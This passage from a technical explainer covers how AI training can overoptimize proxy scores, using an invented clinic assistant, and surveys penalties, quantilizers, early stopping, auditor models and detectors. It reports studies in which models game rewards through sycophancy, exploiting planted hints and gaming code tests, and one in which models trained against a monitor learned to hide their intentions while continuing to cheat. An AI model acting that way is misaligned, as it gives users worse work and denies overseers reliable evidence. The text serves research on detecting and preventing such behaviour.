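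Improvements on a test can carry over to other situations, though. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against public tests for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced these problems on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Having the agents work on several tests at once for each problem may have made narrow fixes less successful, but this is a guess. Keeping some tests out of training was the only way to tell whether an improvement carried over.

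### The clinic's written range

The developer in the invented clinic decides to keep the reward model for satisfaction because patients can recognize a clear explanation more easily than anyone can define one. The score still has an error of kind, since satisfaction isn't health, and an error of scope, since patients give their ratings right after the conversation, if at all. Patients will also read only so much, so a warning takes up space that reassurance could fill. Since only reassurance reliably improves the rating, the developer should expect training to replace warnings with reassurance.

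Before training, the clinic phones a sample of patients a week after their conversations and asks them to explain their treatment in their own words. Suppose that, among patients who have had the illness for over a year, those who gave high ratings usually explain it correctly. Too few recently diagnosed patients took part to tell whether the same is true of them. The developer also compares ratings for good and bad news that the assistant explained equally well, and finds that bad news lowers the rating by about half a point. The clinic then agrees on the following record.

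| | Within the range of validity | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults who have had the diagnosis for over a year and whose symptoms are stable | Children, people with a recent diagnosis, anyone who reports a new symptom |
| Decisions | How to explain a medicine, test result or diet plan that a doctor has already settled | Whether to see a doctor, change a dose or stop a treatment |
| Pressure | λ below 1, counted from the original untrained assistant | Any higher value, until someone has searched for replies that please patients but harm them |
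| Background conditions | Appointments every three months, an open phone line, unchanged treatment guidelines, and no staff bonuses based on ratings | A change in any of these |

Any situation that the record doesn't mention counts as outside the range, because nobody has shown that satisfaction tracks patients' interests there. The inverse reward design method similarly treats a written objective as evidence only about the situations its designer had in mind.

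The entry on pressure refers to the original assistant because repeated training adds up. If one developer trains at λ = 0.6 and a second trains the resulting assistant at λ = 0.6 with the same score, the total is λ = 1.2, even though neither developer exceeded the limit.

The background conditions are the easiest part to forget because they have little to do with the software. Regular appointments give doctors a chance to correct misunderstandings, and the phone line gives worried patients another way to get help. A manager might close the line to save money without thinking of the assistant, so the record names a doctor whom the manager must consult before doing so.

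## Limiting how hard the system pursues the concept

The clinic's record sets a limit on how hard its assistant optimizes, but developers still have to build that limit into the system. They can keep a system close to its baseline, where they have some evidence that the score tracks the target value, or make it cautious wherever the score might be wrong. Either way, they have to supply a number that the method can't work out, such as how closely the score tracks the target.

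### Penalizing distance from the baseline

The usual method for language models subtracts a penalty from the score. If π₀ is the baseline policy and U the proxy score, training searches for the policy π that maximizes

E[U(π)] − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where KL(π‖π₀) is the sum, over all possible answers x, of π(x) × log(π(x)/π₀(x)). The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π favors answers that are rare under π₀. The objective has the same form as the one in Goldilocks' Law, with β equal to 1/λ. Developers often choose a target for the divergence and adjust β during training to stay near it. The penalty is cheap, because both models already assign a probability to every answer.

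Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail when the score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. A policy can then reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the baseline, by making answers above some very high score slightly more common. The table applies their construction to scores with the Student-t distribution from the earlier example (3 degrees of freedom, average zero).

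| The policy favors answers scoring above | Share of its answers above that score | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 15 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

The gain stays the same while the penalty shrinks towards zero. If the errors are unrelated to quality, these answers are no better than ordinary ones, so training does not benefit users. The word "catastrophic" in the title refers to this lack of benefit, which is milder than a breakdown.

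When errors are light-tailed, a policy close to the baseline can't score much higher on average. If the errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises expected quality without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models to see which case applies. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one of the random-token tests was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average score, at a divergence of about 13. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it can't rule out larger errors elsewhere.

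Optimizing against a reward model with light-tailed errors shouldn't lower quality, yet other researchers have found that optimizing against reward models eventually does. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because errors depend on quality. Suppose errors are normally distributed and average zero, but occur only among answers of middling quality. The highest-scoring answers are then middling ones whose errors happened to raise their scores, and selecting harder for score won't improve quality.

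Developers can prevent the heavy-tailed failure by limiting the score to a fixed range, as the clinic's five-point scale does. But the limit can introduce a new error, such as penalizing a trading system no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### Limiting which situations the policy reaches

The penalty used for language models compares what two policies do in the same situation but ignores how often each policy reaches it. In a long task, small changes in behavior can add up. In an insulin simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the baseline in its action probabilities, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

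Their alternative penalizes changes in μ_π(s, a), the share of its time that a policy spends taking each action in each state. They also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence

χ² = E[μ_π(s, a) / μ_base(s, a)] − 1

where E is the average over what the new policy does. KL divergence uses the logarithm of the same ratio. If a policy does something 1,000 times as often as the baseline, the logarithm is only 6.9. For the three policies in the table above, χ² rises from about 9,000 to 91,000 and then 91 million while the KL divergence falls, so moving to rarer and more extreme answers no longer reduces the penalty.

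Training maximizes

J(π, R̃) − σ_R̃ × √(1 − r²) × √χ²

where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the baseline, as in the definition of reward hacking. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. To state the guarantee, let A be the policy's gain in proxy score over the baseline, measured in standard deviations. The true reward, also in standard deviations, then changes by at least

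(1/r) × (A − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)

If this is positive, the concept has not broken down. The guarantee covers only policies that never do anything the baseline never does.

A is at most √χ², so the condition requires that a large enough fraction of the policy's movement away from the baseline shows up as a higher score. That fraction is 44% at r = 0.9, 87% at r = 0.5 and 99.5% at r = 0.1. With a weak proxy, almost any movement that doesn't directly raise the score is a reason for suspicion.

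Nobody can calculate μ_π exactly in a realistic task, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's behavior from the baseline's and use its output to estimate the ratio. They alternate between updating the policy and updating this network.

They compared the methods in the five tasks where unrestricted optimization had ended below the baseline. The table shows true reward, and higher is better.

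| Task | Baseline | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72,600 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

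The advantage is largest in insulin dosing, where small changes accumulate. The results in the last row are close because a chatbot that gives a single answer has no later states, so the two methods differ only in the type of divergence. The distinction matters more for systems that hold long conversations or use tools.

These figures probably overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths and reported results for the one with the highest true reward, which a developer couldn't observe outside a simulation.

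### Training against the worst plausible target

A developer who knows only that the score has a certain correlation with the true reward can't tell which of many possible true rewards is the right one. The April 2026 method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* prepares for all of them. For any policy, a formula gives the result under the least favorable reward that has correlation r with the proxy. In standard deviations from the baseline, that result is

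r × A − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − A²)

and training raises it as far as possible.

This expression becomes positive when A exceeds √(1 − r²) × √χ², exactly when Laidlaw and colleagues' bound does. The new method therefore doesn't prove any policy safe that the older bound would have rejected. But it can compare policies more accurately, because it uses the exact worst case, while the older bound can be too pessimistic.

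One version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in traffic. It also identifies the weights under which the policy would perform worst, so a developer can see which part of the score to repair. In tests with features that were absent from training, its worst-case results declined, while those of the general version hardly changed.

Across the five tasks, the new methods had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and comparable true rewards. The worst-case figures depend on how the evaluation treats behavior that the baseline never shows, because the correlation does not constrain rewards there and the worst possible reward has no lower limit. The researchers left runs with such behavior out of the worst-case averages and reported its frequency separately. They also found that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained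 the comparison network too little, and that training it longer made the older method's policies spend much less time in unfamiliar situations.

The choice of r is still unsettled. The researchers tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. This method doesn't reveal the true correlation, because assuming a higher r makes the worst case look better for any policy that raises the score.

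### Stopping before the score turns

Another option is to optimize the score without a penalty and stop in time. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from the geometry of the problem. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's value depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

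Training on the proxy moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face of the solid, then moves it along that face. If the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, the first stretch raises both rewards. Along the face, the proxy reward may keep rising while the true reward falls.

The developer supplies an upper limit for θ and stops training at the first step where

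(gain in proxy score) / (distance moved) < sin θ × ‖R̃‖

Here ‖R̃‖ is the length of the proxy's direction vector, excluding any part that no policy can affect. It is also the fastest rate at which the score can rise. If θ is at most 30 degrees, training stops when the score rises at less than half that rate. Until then, every reward within 30 degrees of the proxy is rising too.

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 trials in small simulated environments, such as grids and branching trees. Without early stopping, the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of them. That figure includes trials that ended above the baseline, which the correlation-based definition wouldn't count as reward hacking. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but using it meant losing 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

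If the true angle is larger than the developer's limit, the policy may do as badly as it would with no stopping rule, whereas a smaller angle only means that training stops sooner than necessary. Applying the rule also requires estimating the policy's distribution over states and actions, which takes a lot of computation in a large environment.

### Sampling from the better part of the baseline

A quantilizer limits optimization when the system chooses an action. It takes a baseline distribution, such as the actions people normally take, ranks the actions by proxy score, and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of choosing the highest-scoring one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced this idea from MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor and gave the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and does not take into account whether it causes a crash.

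Suppose the baseline is 1,000 trading strategies that people have used, all equally likely, and one of them would cause a crash costing $50 million. Choosing at random has an expected cost of $50,000. A quantilizer with q = 10% chooses at random among the 100 most profitable. If the dangerous strategy is one of them, its probability rises to 1 in 100 and the expected cost to $500,000; otherwise, the cost is zero. A system that always chose the most profitable strategy would incur the full $50 million if that strategy were the dangerous one.

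The general rule is that no action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as before. For any harm whose cost is never negative,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the baseline

With q = 10%, the expected damage from a rare harm can increase at most tenfold. The developer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful or how the score misjudges them.

A KL limit protects much less against rare events than sampling from the top 10% does. Sampling from the top 10% produces a KL divergence of at most 2.3, but a policy trained under a KL limit of 2.3 could take an action with a baseline probability of one in a million about 20% of the time.

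The quantilizer's bound is relative to the baseline, so if the baseline's disaster risk is already too high, choosing from the top 10% can make it up to ten times higher. The bound also applies to each choice separately. If a system makes five choices in a row, each from the top 10%, a particular sequence can become 100,000 times as probable. Ranking whole plans avoids this, but requires a baseline distribution over plans. A quantilizer also never does anything that the baseline wouldn't, which excludes new solutions along with new disasters. *Explained simply quantilizers* says the choice of percentage depends on risk tolerance, since a smaller percentage makes the system more effective but riskier.

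### Caution where the score may be wrong

A developer can also leave the system free to depart from its baseline but make it cautious in places where the score is doubtful. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a stated reward as an observation about what its designer wants. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behavior in the situations they have in mind. By Bayes' rule,

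P(true reward | stated reward, training situations) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward, training situations) × P(true reward)

A designer might reward a delivery robot for short journeys and penalize it for driving on grass. If none of the training maps had ice, rewards that treat ice as harmless and rewards that treat it as terrible would lead to the same behavior in training. Both would remain plausible given the stated reward.

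The robot then has to act on several interpretations of its objective, which *Inverse Reward Design* uses to plan risk-averse behavior. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists some ways to do this, such as maximizing the worst-case reward for each state or for the whole route. Suppose a short route across ice is worth 10, 8 or −40 points, depending on the interpretation, and a detour is worth 6 under all of them. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. It gives up at most 4 points if the ice is harmless, and it avoids the risk of ending up 46 points worse off.

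The calculation has to compare many possible rewards, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. The possible rewards must also include the distinction that matters. If the robot's sensors register ice as ordinary road, every possible reward scores ice the same as road, and the robot has no reason to be cautious.

Disagreement between estimates can serve as a simpler sign of doubt. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several value estimators, collects several ratings of each action, and ranks actions by

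μ / (1 + k × (a × σ_m + b × σ_h))

where μ is the average estimated value, σ_m measures disagreement between the estimators, σ_h measures disagreement between the raters, and k, a and b set the size of the discount. In the experiments k was 2 and the other two were 0.5. An action with an estimated value of 4 and both disagreements equal to 1 is then discounted to 1.33.

On a ten-by-ten grid with three traps that gave a misleading reward, a standard agent visited the traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes, and Singha's agent visited them 274 times. But Singha's agent had an average observed reward of only 1.23, and the reward for reaching the goal was 10, so it can't have reached it often. The simulated raters were noisiest at the traps, which strongly indicated what to avoid. If raters agree on a wrong answer, σ_h provides no warning. Training took two to three times as much computation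 as with a single estimator.

The formula has another problem when values are negative. Dividing −10 by 2 gives −5, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better. Singha proves that the score falls with uncertainty only for actions with positive estimated value. A developer would have to shift the values, or subtract the discount instead of dividing by it, to use the method where every option has a negative value.

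### How much caution, and at what cost

Armstrong objects that methods like these don't settle how cautious a system should be. The same problem applies to Armstrong's own suggestion in *Reward splintering for AI design*, which is to use "a conservative mix" when several ways of extending a value remain open. Someone still has to decide how conservative the mix should be.

The results partly answer this objection by replacing a vague question about caution with a narrower one about the score, and by showing what happens if the developer gets the answer wrong.

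| Method | What the developer must supply | If the developer is too optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | β, or a target divergence | Quality can fall while the score rises |
| χ² penalty or worst-case training | Correlation r under the baseline | The guarantee no longer applies |
| Early stopping | Largest plausible angle θ | The policy may do as badly as with no limit |
| Quantilizer | Rate of harm under the baseline, and the rate people will accept | Harm exceeds the accepted rate in proportion to the mistake |
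| Inverse reward design | The possible true rewards and their probabilities | The system may ignore the reading that matters |
| Uncertainty discounting | Size of the discount | The system may exploit errors it was unsure about |

Of these methods, the quantilizer needs the least input from people. If they estimate the baseline rate of harm and agree on the highest rate they would accept, the smallest safe q is the estimated baseline rate divided by the highest acceptable rate. If the true baseline rate is twice the estimate, the limit on harm doubles too, but it doesn't disappear. Whichever method people use, they still have to decide how much harm to accept.

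The other common objection is that caution gives up benefits, and early stopping shows that the loss can be large. The loss depends mainly on whether good behavior is close to what the baseline already does. The χ² penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the insulin task, but only about 11% in the pandemic task. The penalties were tuned using the true reward, so a developer should expect somewhat less. A cautious method can find good results that are already fairly common under the baseline, but if they require something the baseline almost never does, the developer has to choose between accepting more risk and improving the concept.

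### The clinic's limit

The developer in the invented clinic first tries the correlation-based guarantee on the three kinds of reply from the earlier estimate. At λ = 1, the satisfaction score has risen by 0.50 standard deviations, more than the 0.37 the guarantee requires, so patients are better off than with the untrained assistant. At λ = 1.5, the score has risen by 0.76, less than the required 0.78, so the guarantee no longer applies, and the concept has in fact just broken down.

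The rule works here because the calculation uses the true share of falsely reassuring replies. If a sample happened to contain none, every clear reply in it would have a high score and a high value, and every clumsy reply would have a low score and a low value. The correlation would be exactly 1, so the formula would set the penalty to zero, removing all restraint even though the replies missing from the sample are the reason restraint is needed.

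A quantilizer is less sensitive to this mistake. The assistant would write many drafts of each explanation, the reward model would rank them, and the clinic would send one chosen at random from the top fraction. The results below use the same invented shares and values.

| Drafts to choose from | Falsely reassuring replies | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| Top 50% | 0.2% | 0.98 |
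| Top 10% | 1% | 0.89 |
| Top 2% | 5% | 0.45 |
| Top 1% | 10% | −0.10 |

Training at λ = 1 gave an average value of 0.62, with 1.1% of replies falsely reassuring. Choosing from the top half does better on both measures. Training gives extra weight to the highest-scoring replies, which are the falsely reassuring ones, while the quantilizer weights all drafts above the cutoff equally. This advantage depends on about half of the drafts being clear. If only one in a hundred were clear, the top half would consist almost entirely of clumsy replies.

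To choose the fraction, doctors read 3,000 of the untrained assistant's explanations and find three that are falsely reassuring. Allowing for chance, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.26%. The clinic decides it can accept 0.6%, because patients see a doctor every three months. Choosing from the top half can at most double the rate, to 0.52%.

The developer chooses to generate 20 drafts of each explanation and send one of the best ten at random. The average value is about 0.89 instead of 0.98, because some batches contain fewer than ten clear drafts. Each explanation also takes twenty times as much computation to write, but the clinic can change the fraction without retraining the assistant. For a similar reason, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* recommends applying preferences after training when objectives may change.

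The clinic also has to amend its record, because selecting among drafts adds to the pressure from training. An assistant trained at λ = 0.5 gives falsely reassuring replies 0.3% of the time, and choosing from the top half of its drafts could double that to 0.6%, even before allowing for error in the doctors' count. Under the new entry, the clinic may therefore select from the top half only when it uses the original, untrained assistant.

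## Checking the score against independent evidence

The clinic's limit depends on estimates that could be wrong, so someone has to keep checking whether patients are better off. The basic test compares the proxy score with an independent measure of quality that nobody uses for training or for choosing between drafts. This measure usually takes far more work to obtain than the score, so the clinic can apply it only to a sample of replies. If the score rises while the independent measure falls, the value concept has probably stopped tracking the target value.

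### How the true score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of the labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked both scores. As the proxy score climbed, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

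Let d be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. In best-of-n sampling, a system writes n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The gain in gold score is then close to

d × (α − β × d)

and with reinforcement learning it is close to

d × (α − β × log d)

Gao and colleagues estimated α and β from their experiments. Roughly, α reflects how useful the proxy is at first, and β how quickly its errors reduce that benefit. They fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

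For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. Since the KL divergence is d squared, the gain disappears at four times the divergence at which it peaked. With reinforcement learning, it disappears at about 7.4 times. The concept breaks down only when the gain is gone, because until then people are still better off than at the baseline. A fall in the independent measure therefore gives some warning, if somebody notices it.

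Reinforcement learning also required far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may be quite wrong for the other.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends these curves to methods that train a language model directly on people's choices. Overoptimization still occurs in these methods, even without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits their results, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

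Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they found no neat rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their simplified model, labels follow the true reward apart from random noise, and the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

- K is the KL divergence that the developer allows.
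- M is the number of comparisons.
- p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.
- σ measures how widely the true reward varies.

Once the KL divergence, K, passes roughly log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons, further optimization gains little and may do harm. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this threshold by only about 2.3. If p is 1%, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the ceiling from 4.2σ to 4.7σ. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The rule doesn't cover mistakes shared by all the labelers, which more data would only repeat.

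In these experiments, a model could supply the independent score for any answer at little cost, but the clinic has to pay a doctor for each score.

### How many audits the clinic needs

Suppose the clinic's doctors audit a random sample of explanations without seeing the patients' ratings. An explanation passes if it is accurate and leaves out nothing the patient needs to know. With the original assistant, 80% of patients give four or five stars, and 92% of audited explanations pass. In the three months after the clinic starts sending replies from the better half of the drafts, the share of patients giving four or five stars rises to 88% and the pass rate falls to 88%. It is worrying that the two measures moved in opposite directions, even though they happen to be equal now.

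Chance alone could produce a fall in the pass rate. For n audits in each period, the standard error of the difference, which is roughly how far chance would typically move it, is

√((0.92 × 0.08 + 0.88 × 0.12) / n)

| Audits in each period | Standard error | Size of the fall in standard errors | Chance of observing a fall of at least two standard errors, if the true fall is four points |
|---|---|---|---|
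| 200 | 3.0 points | 1.3 | 25% |
| 500 | 1.9 points | 2.1 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 3.0 | 84% |

Even if nothing had changed, a fall this large would occur about one time in eleven with 200 audits and about one time in 700 with 1,000.

A small set of audits is most misleading when it seems to show no change. If quality has fallen by four points, a manager with 200 audits will usually be able to report "no significant change". So the clinic should decide in advance on the smallest fall that would make it act, then run enough audits to detect it. Detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many audits.

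The clinic can go back to sending unselected drafts before it is certain, since that requires no retraining, and the doctors can read more replies in the meantime. It should also check that the two periods are comparable, because the doctors may have become stricter or more patients with complicated illnesses may have joined. To find out whether the doctors have become stricter, the clinic can mix old replies in with the new ones without telling them which are which. To account for a change in the patients, it can keep the original assistant running for a random share of them.

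The earlier estimate predicted an improvement, but it allowed for only three kinds of reply. If most of the failed explanations turn out to lack a warning, the estimate left out the most common kind of failed reply.

As the earlier estimate showed, a random sample can easily miss the falsely reassuring drafts. But they make up a tenth of the drafts with the top 1% of satisfaction scores, so 200 audits from that top 1% should find about 20. The clinic also needs the random sample, because the targeted one can't show how good the typical reply is.

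### Disagreement among reward models

Doctors' time is expensive, so researchers have looked for warning signs that a computer can collect from every reply. One is disagreement, which Singha's method used to discount doubtful actions. Here, disagreement means that several reward models give the same answer very different scores.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that combining the scores of several reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. Groups of separately pretrained models (pretraining is the long first stage of training on general text) did better than groups whose members differed only in later fine-tuning. Even then, some tricks worked on every model in the group because the models all made similar errors.

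Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement can't reveal such errors. Suppose there are J reward models, and each one's error on an answer is the sum of a shared part c and a part u of its own, all independent of each other. Then

variance of the error in the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u)

The shared part doesn't appear in the second formula at all. The table applies both to two invented panels of five models.

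| Panel | Var(c) | Var(u) | Expected disagreement | Variance of the error in the average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate errors | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Mostly shared errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The second panel's models disagree a tenth as much, but their average score is much less reliable. The five models together are about as informative as 1.1 independent ones, and adding more would hardly help. Shared errors are likely in practice because, as *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out, developers often build an ensemble's members from the same base model. Afrin and Shihab also cite experiments by Gleave and Irving in which a reward model's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors.

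Disagreement is still a useful reason to look at an answer. Agreement among related models is weak evidence that the answer is good.

### Looking inside the models

A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, before reducing the list to a score. Two answers with the same score can have quite different representations, so a detector that examines the representations may be able to find differences that don't show up in the score.

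One such method looks for outliers. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes InfoRM, a reward model trained to compress its representation of answers to what helps predict preferences. In that representation, ordinary answers form compact groups, while answers from an overoptimized policy tend to fall far outside them. The Cluster Separation Index flags these extreme outliers. But an outlier may be a good answer of an unfamiliar kind, and an exploit that resembles ordinary answers won't stand out.

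Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a detector on deliberate exploits. They keep a reward model fixed and set two other models against each other. The Hacker, a language model, learns to write answers that get a high reward while avoiding detection. The Auditor, a small network, learns to recognize those answers from the reward model's internal representations. It also trains on answers that people preferred in the original data, as examples of genuine quality. The Hacker's training signal is

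reward + λ × log A

where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and λ sets how much avoiding detection matters. Not every high-scoring answer from the Hacker is an exploit. The researchers therefore favor those that score higher than the preferred answer but differ from the rejected one in ways that don't match people's preferences.

To test the Auditor, Beigi and colleagues collected 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with a reward above 0.85. The table gives average scores.

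| Measure | Genuine answers | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, from the text alone | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

Depending on the task, the Auditor wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of genuine answers and missed 5% to 9% of exploits. It did worse on kinds of exploit it had not been trained on, as measured by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random exploit as more suspicious than a random genuine answer (0.5 is no better than guessing). When the Auditor was trained on sycophancy and tested on excessive length, or the reverse, the AUC was 0.75 to 0.77. Between either of these and gaming code tests, it was only 0.55 to 0.62.

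Developers can also multiply each reward by a power of A during training, so that suspected exploits receive little reward. Beigi and colleagues compared this with other defenses on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The figures are rates of bad behavior after training.

| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming code tests |
|---|---|---|
| None with reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 56.9% |
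| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 36.1% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The Auditor did best, though the model still gamed the code tests almost five times as often as before. Once a developer trains a system with a detector, the detector becomes part of what the system optimizes and no longer provides independent evidence. Beigi and colleagues expect the Auditor to withstand ordinary training because it has already faced a model that was trying to evade it. They may be right, but in an experiment by Baker and colleagues, described in Wang and colleagues' survey, training against a monitor taught models to hide their intentions and keep cheating. A developer who trains with one detector should keep a different one out of training as an independent check.

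### Gradient fingerprints

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) examines the language model that wrote the answer, rather than the reward model. Each response has a gradient, which shows how to adjust the language model's internal settings to make that response more likely. Two responses may read alike but have different gradients if one came from working through the problem and the other from a shortcut. The method has five steps.

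1. Choose the five layers of the model where the internal representation changes most, and calculate gradients for a small number of added settings in those layers.
2. Compress each gradient into a shorter list of numbers, the fingerprint.
3. Sort the fingerprints into two groups.
4. Read the 16 responses closest to the center of each group, and label the group as hacking or genuine.
5. Score every response by its relative distance from the two centers.

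In the experiments, a strong language model did the reading in step 4, in place of a human expert.

The researchers used mathematics and coding problems with the right answer hidden in the prompt, for example as a problem number, and multiple-choice logic questions where a model could guess. To find out whether a model had relied on a hidden answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model still answered correctly. If it didn't, it had been relying on the hint.

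The F1 score combines the share of hacks that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Fingerprints scored about 80% on both code and logic. A language model that read the responses scored about 10% on code and 40% on logic, because a response that exploits a shortcut can still contain plausible reasoning.

Performance dropped when more than 90% of the responses were hacks, because the sorting method tends to make groups of similar size. It would probably also drop when hacks are very rare, as they are at the clinic.

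Wang, Pham and colleagues also used fingerprints to select training data. They started with a partly corrupted model that truly solved 30.5% of the mathematics problems. Further training on responses that passed the check raised this to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% for training on a random selection of correct answers. A model trained without hints from the start solved 48.4%, so filtering recovered only part of the loss.

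### Finding when exploitation began

Developers also need to know when exploitation started so that they can return to an earlier version of the system. This is hard to study because real training provides no record of when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by deliberately introducing the flaw to be exploited.

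Researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on two tasks: following detailed instructions and answering health questions. A larger model graded each answer against a rubric, and a second judge added half a point if the answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a warm closing phrase, self-praise or a fixed format. Training used the total, but the researchers also recorded the grade without the bonus. That grade isn't independent evidence, because it was part of the total, but comparing the two shows how much of a rise in the total came from the bonus.

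Six of the eight combinations of task and feature led to reward hacking. In those runs, the total score kept rising while the grade without the bonus leveled off or fell. The researchers counted exploitation as starting at the first training step where the gap between the two scores and the share of top-scoring answers with the planted feature had each passed a threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the step that came up most often.

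They then gave several detectors the training logs, which included the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores but not the separate grades. One detector was an AI agent that could compare early and late answers, run calculations and narrow down when exploitation began. The simpler monitors were language models that read three answers and the accompanying reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The table shows each detector's estimate of the step at which exploitation began.

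| Task and planted feature | Reference | Searching agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Health, certain words | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Health, warm closing phrases | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 454 | Missed |

The fixed monitor missed the exploitation in all three health runs, as did a second version that also received the total scores. A single answer with a kind closing phrase looks normal, and only a comparison over time shows that nearly every answer has begun to end that way. General-purpose coding agents found exploitation in all six runs but dated it less accurately than the searching agent.

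The searching agent's date for the fixed format is better than it looks, because exploitation grew slowly in that run and its start ranges from step 301 to step 443 depending on the threshold. The agents had more opportunity to investigate than the fixed monitors. Each run contained one planted flaw, but a real judge is likely to have several. Exploitation occurred in all six runs, so the comparison can't show how often these detectors would raise a false alarm in a run without it.

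The study also suggests looking first at features that already tend to accompany good answers early in training, because within each task the model began exploiting those sooner. Warm closing phrases went with success on the health questions from the start, and the model was exploiting them by step 68. Self-praise tended to go with failure, and the model took until step 460 to exploit it. At the clinic, reassurance often accompanies a good explanation, so it is a likely early target.

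On a separate health test, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without any bonus. It scored 44.4 after training with a bonus for certain words and 43.2 with a bonus for warm phrases, so exploiting these bonuses removed much of the possible improvement. Only the self-praise bonus lowered the score below its starting point, to 36.1. A developer who checked only whether the model scored higher than before training would have missed the damage in the other two runs.

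### Cheap detectors and rare failures

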